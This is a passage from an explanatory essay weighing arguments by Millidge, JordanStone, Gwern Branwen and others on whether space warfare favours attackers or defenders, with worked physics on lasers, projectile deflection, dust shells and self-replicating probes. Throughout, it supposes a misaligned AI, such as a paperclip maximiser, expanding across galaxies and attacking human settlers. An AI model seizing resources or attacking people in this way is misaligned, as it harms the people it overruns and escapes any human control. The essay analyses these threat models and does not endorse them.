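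The last weapon Millidge considers is an invasion fleet, which he expects would have to brake for thousands of years in full view of the defenders. This is reasonable for large ships, but a 30-gram replicator with a fusion rocket would be visible for only about six to eleven days before it stopped. Millidge does expect the attacker to use small self-replicating probes late in the war, after bombardment has opened gaps in the defences. They would multiply in the wreckage and attack from inside the galaxy, where signals take centuries, not the millions of years needed between galaxies.

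To survive all this, Millidge's defenders pull hydrogen out of their stars in advance and carry it on billions of habitats with irregular orbits. They also keep spare factories cold and hidden, and watch their whole galaxy for intruders. These preparations make them somewhat less efficient and prevent them from building dense centres of computing, where short distances would allow faster thought.

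He doubts that such wars would happen often, because an AI that wanted only to make as many paperclips as possible would lose more by invading a prepared neighbouring galaxy than it could gain. This argument applies only to defenders who already hold a galaxy, or at least a well-defended part of one.

### Checking the physics

Space-Warfare-Analysis' *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned critique of Millidge's essay, accepts his conclusion but disputes many of the steps in his argument. Its main objection is that his laser beams would spread out too much to work. Millidge suggests optics thousands of kilometres across, while the critique puts the necessary width at 100 billion to 1 trillion kilometres.

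Both are wrong. By the critique's own formula, focusing one-micrometre infrared light to a 300-km spot at Andromeda's distance takes optics about 10¹¹ metres wide, or about two thirds of the Earth–Sun distance. Millidge also says, correctly, that a telescope would have to be 100 times as wide as the Earth–Sun distance to make out a one-kilometre region in Andromeda, which implies a similar width for the laser.

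The mistake makes little difference when the target is a planet. Optics 5,000 km wide would spread the beam over a radius of about 6 million km, but a beam of 10³⁵ watts would still deliver enough energy to vaporise Earth in about 15 minutes. Even the output of one Sun-like star, spread over the same area, would be about 2,700 times as intense as sunlight on Earth.

The critique also argues that a galaxy-wide array could not coordinate its lasers during a battle, because signals between them would take thousands of years. But an attacker could set the schedule long before firing at a planet. Millidge suggests hiding behind black holes, but the critique is right that they make poor shields, because a black hole's gravity bends light around the hole and focuses some of it on the far side.

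In the critique's example, a million-tonne projectile travels towards a target at 0.9c and must be shifted 100 km to miss it. The defender sees it one light hour out and pushes it sideways at 25 metres per second, which takes about 10²⁰ joules by the critique's estimate. Light pressure alone could do this with less than a fifth of that energy, and boiling material off the surface should take even less. Even 10²⁰ joules is only about a millionth of the projectile's kinetic energy, so the critique's figure supports Millidge's claim that deflection takes little energy.

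A more serious problem is that the critique overestimates the time available. It allows 4,000 seconds, the time the projectile takes to cover one light hour. But by the time the defender sees the projectile at that distance, it is only 400 seconds from impact. The defender's beam then needs time to reach it, which leaves about 210 seconds to push it. Elsewhere, the critique has projectiles arriving years before their own light, which is impossible, and braking before impact, which would serve no purpose.

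The table allows for both delays and keeps the critique's high energy requirement. The projectile must move 100 km sideways to miss a habitat, and perhaps 6,400 km to miss Earth. An object this heavy would be almost 100 metres across, and a telescope like the Rubin Observatory could see its hot front about five hours before impact if pointed in the right direction.

| First sighting before impact | Laser power to save a habitat | Laser power to save Earth | Minimum width of optics |
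|---|---|---|---|
| 400 seconds | 10¹⁹ W | 6 × 10²⁰ W | 2 km |
| 5 hours | 5 × 10¹⁵ W | 3 × 10¹⁷ W | 70 km |
| 30 days | 2 × 10¹¹ W | 1.5 × 10¹³ W | 10,000 km |

Seeing the projectile ten times earlier cuts the power needed by a factor of a hundred. With a month's notice, a laser as powerful as Starshot's could save a habitat, but its optics would have to be almost as wide as Earth. With five hours' notice, saving Earth would take more than 15,000 times all the power humanity uses today, but less than a billionth of the Sun's output. A civilization with even a small part of a Dyson swarm could therefore stop projectiles that a planet-bound one could not.

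Millidge expects attackers to make deflection harder by having projectiles split into swarms near the target and dodge at random. He thinks defenders would usually win, because each projectile has limited fuel for dodging while the lasers can keep firing. But that depends on how many projectiles arrive at once, since each laser can push only one at a time.

### Dust barriers

Millidge also suggests spreading dust along likely approach routes, where it would damage incoming craft and make them visible. JordanStone's 2026 post similarly proposes large debris fields around inhabited systems.

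The mass of dust needed depends strongly on where the barrier has to be and how fast the probe is moving. For a 95% chance of stopping a one-square-centimetre probe at 0.5c, the defender needs an average of three grains in its path that are large enough to destroy it. A complete shell of such dust at Earth's distance from the Sun would weigh about 490 trillion tonnes, as much as an asteroid 70 km across. Stopping a probe at 0.99c would take only about a fortieth as much dust, since smaller grains would be fatal, but stopping one at 0.1c would take 30 times as much.

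A shell this close would stop projectiles but not replicators, because a replicator that is going to land will already have slowed down. A replicator that takes a year to brake from 0.5c starts braking a quarter of a light year out. A full shell at that distance would weigh as much as 20 Earths. Defenders who knew where the probes were coming from could build a much smaller screen, but the probes could avoid it with a small change of course if they detected it in time. Dust therefore protects best against fast weapons that don't brake. It would also endanger the defenders' own fast ships.

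### The case for the attacker

JordanStone argued in 2025 that weapons have always been more powerful than defences. Countries take centuries to build, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. He couldn't think of a defence against a replicator that studied its enemy and redesigned itself with better weapons. He acknowledged that most people he had discussed this with disagreed.

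His argument also depends on how many groups could build such machines. A galaxy of independent star systems would contain many, and only one would have to do it. If each of 100,000 systems had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of releasing the machines, a release would become more likely than not within about 7,000 years. He put the chance that self-replicating machines could destroy a galactic civilization at 75%.

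By February 2026 he had changed his mind about part of this. He now thinks basic physics probably favours the defender, and that replicators may be easy to defend against unless they first grow powerful in uninhabited space. This makes empty systems the main danger and strengthens the case for watching or settling them early.

Gwern Branwen's *Colder Wars*, which compares space warfare with the early nuclear arms race, is more pessimistic. An attack could come from any direction with almost no warning and destroy a whole world, and Branwen sees no reliable defence. Each side would therefore want to strike first. On Earth, the threat of retaliation discourages a first strike, partly because investigators can trace a nuclear weapon to its maker. In space, an attacker could use a comet from the victim's own system, or steal one from a third party and let that party take the blame.

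His examples differ greatly in difficulty. Accelerating a comet like Halley's to 0.5c would take about two and a half hours of the Sun's entire output, before any losses. Accelerating Neptune's moon Triton, his example of a larger weapon, would take about 25,000 years of that output. A comet falling from the outer solar system would need little energy but would take more than 40 years to reach Earth's orbit. Defenders who tracked such comets would have time to deflect one.

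Branwen points out that shattering an incoming body doesn't remove its mass or energy. Millidge answers that the defender only has to make it miss. Branwen concedes that a network of telescopes with a powerful laser would probably defeat a fleet of spaceships, but notes that an asteroid could carry lasers too and would need to survive only until impact. He calls the balance between attacker and defender unclear, but assumes for the rest of his argument that the attacker wins, so his case for striking first depends on that assumption.

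His point about retaliation applies even more strongly to a misaligned AI. Settlers from Earth would know who had attacked them, but they might be unable to threaten anything the AI valued. If it had copies in many systems, destroying one copy would hardly hurt it.

### What decides the outcome

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how advanced the two sides are. Millidge assumes they are equally advanced, which, according to the critique, comes close to assuming the answer. A commenter on JordanStone's first post argued that mature civilizations would have similar knowledge of physics, so no outsider could surprise them with a much better weapon. That may be true of two civilizations millions of years old, but human settlers who left Earth before an AI took over could be centuries behind it in technology by the time its probes arrived.

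Millidge thinks a surprise attack could destroy a young civilization using few resources, because its industry would still be on planets or around stars, where an attacker can predict its position. Settlers who learn about an expansion only when its first probe lands will have made none of the preparations he describes.

Spreading out helps defenders, but more distance doesn't always make them safer. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg says that everything in Earth orbit is dangerously close together, while people on different planets are harder to attack. Better transport between stars could make individual star systems vulnerable again. He expects peace on the largest scales, because the expansion of the universe carries the two sides apart.

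The hardest question is what happens if one replicator gets through. Light replicators undermine Millidge's energy argument, because launching them takes so little of a Dyson swarm's energy. The defender can't count on stopping all of them. Even if it has an independent 99.9% chance of intercepting each of 1,000 probes, there is a 63% chance that at least one lands.

However, a replicator that lands is still only a small factory. Suppose it becomes dangerous at a million tonnes, and patrols have a 20% chance of finding it each year. If it doubles once a year, it needs 35 years to grow that large and has a 0.04% chance of staying hidden until then. If it doubles every two weeks, it needs 16 months and has a 74% chance of staying hidden. The defender's best protection against survivors is therefore to search its own system thoroughly, but the search works less well the faster replicators can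 grow.

### Matching the warning to the defender

The table compares what three kinds of civilization could do with a warning if they notice the first visible sign and start work at once.

| Warning | One planet | One planetary system | Many stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | Send an alarm, copy records and take shelter | Aim existing lasers and move habitats | Alert other systems |
| Years | Launch small archives and begin building defences | Add lasers and search asteroids | Strengthen the nearest systems |
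| Centuries | Build industry in space and disperse | Build a Dyson swarm and settle nearby stars | Send help and occupy likely targets |
| Millennia | Settle other stars | Spread across many systems | Prepare defences far ahead of the front |

A civilization spread across a star system would already have lasers and telescopes, and could make good use of even a few days. After ten days, a habitat moving 1 metre per second faster than expected would be more than 800 km from its predicted position, far enough to escape Millidge's narrow beam. If a civilization spread over many stars lost one system, defenders in the others would learn from the attack.

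People on one planet would have to build almost everything after the warning began. Saving Earth with five hours' notice of a projectile would take 3 × 10¹⁷ watts, so they would have to double their present power use about 14 times. At one to two years per doubling, that takes 14 to 28 years. Wiblin thinks humanity could almost certainly put backup settlements on random orbits around the Sun within 1,000 years, but an AI-run industry might do it in decades. Rushing to build that industry could produce a second misaligned AI.

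An extra decade or two of warning could therefore decide whether a planet-bound civilization had any defence, while the other two would mainly use it to improve the defences they already had. Settlers on a single planet at Proxima Centauri would have 16 days' warning of a direct launch from the solar system at 0.99c and about four years at 0.5c. Neither is long enough for 14 doublings. At 0.1c they would have 38 years, which might be enough if they already had the machines needed to start.
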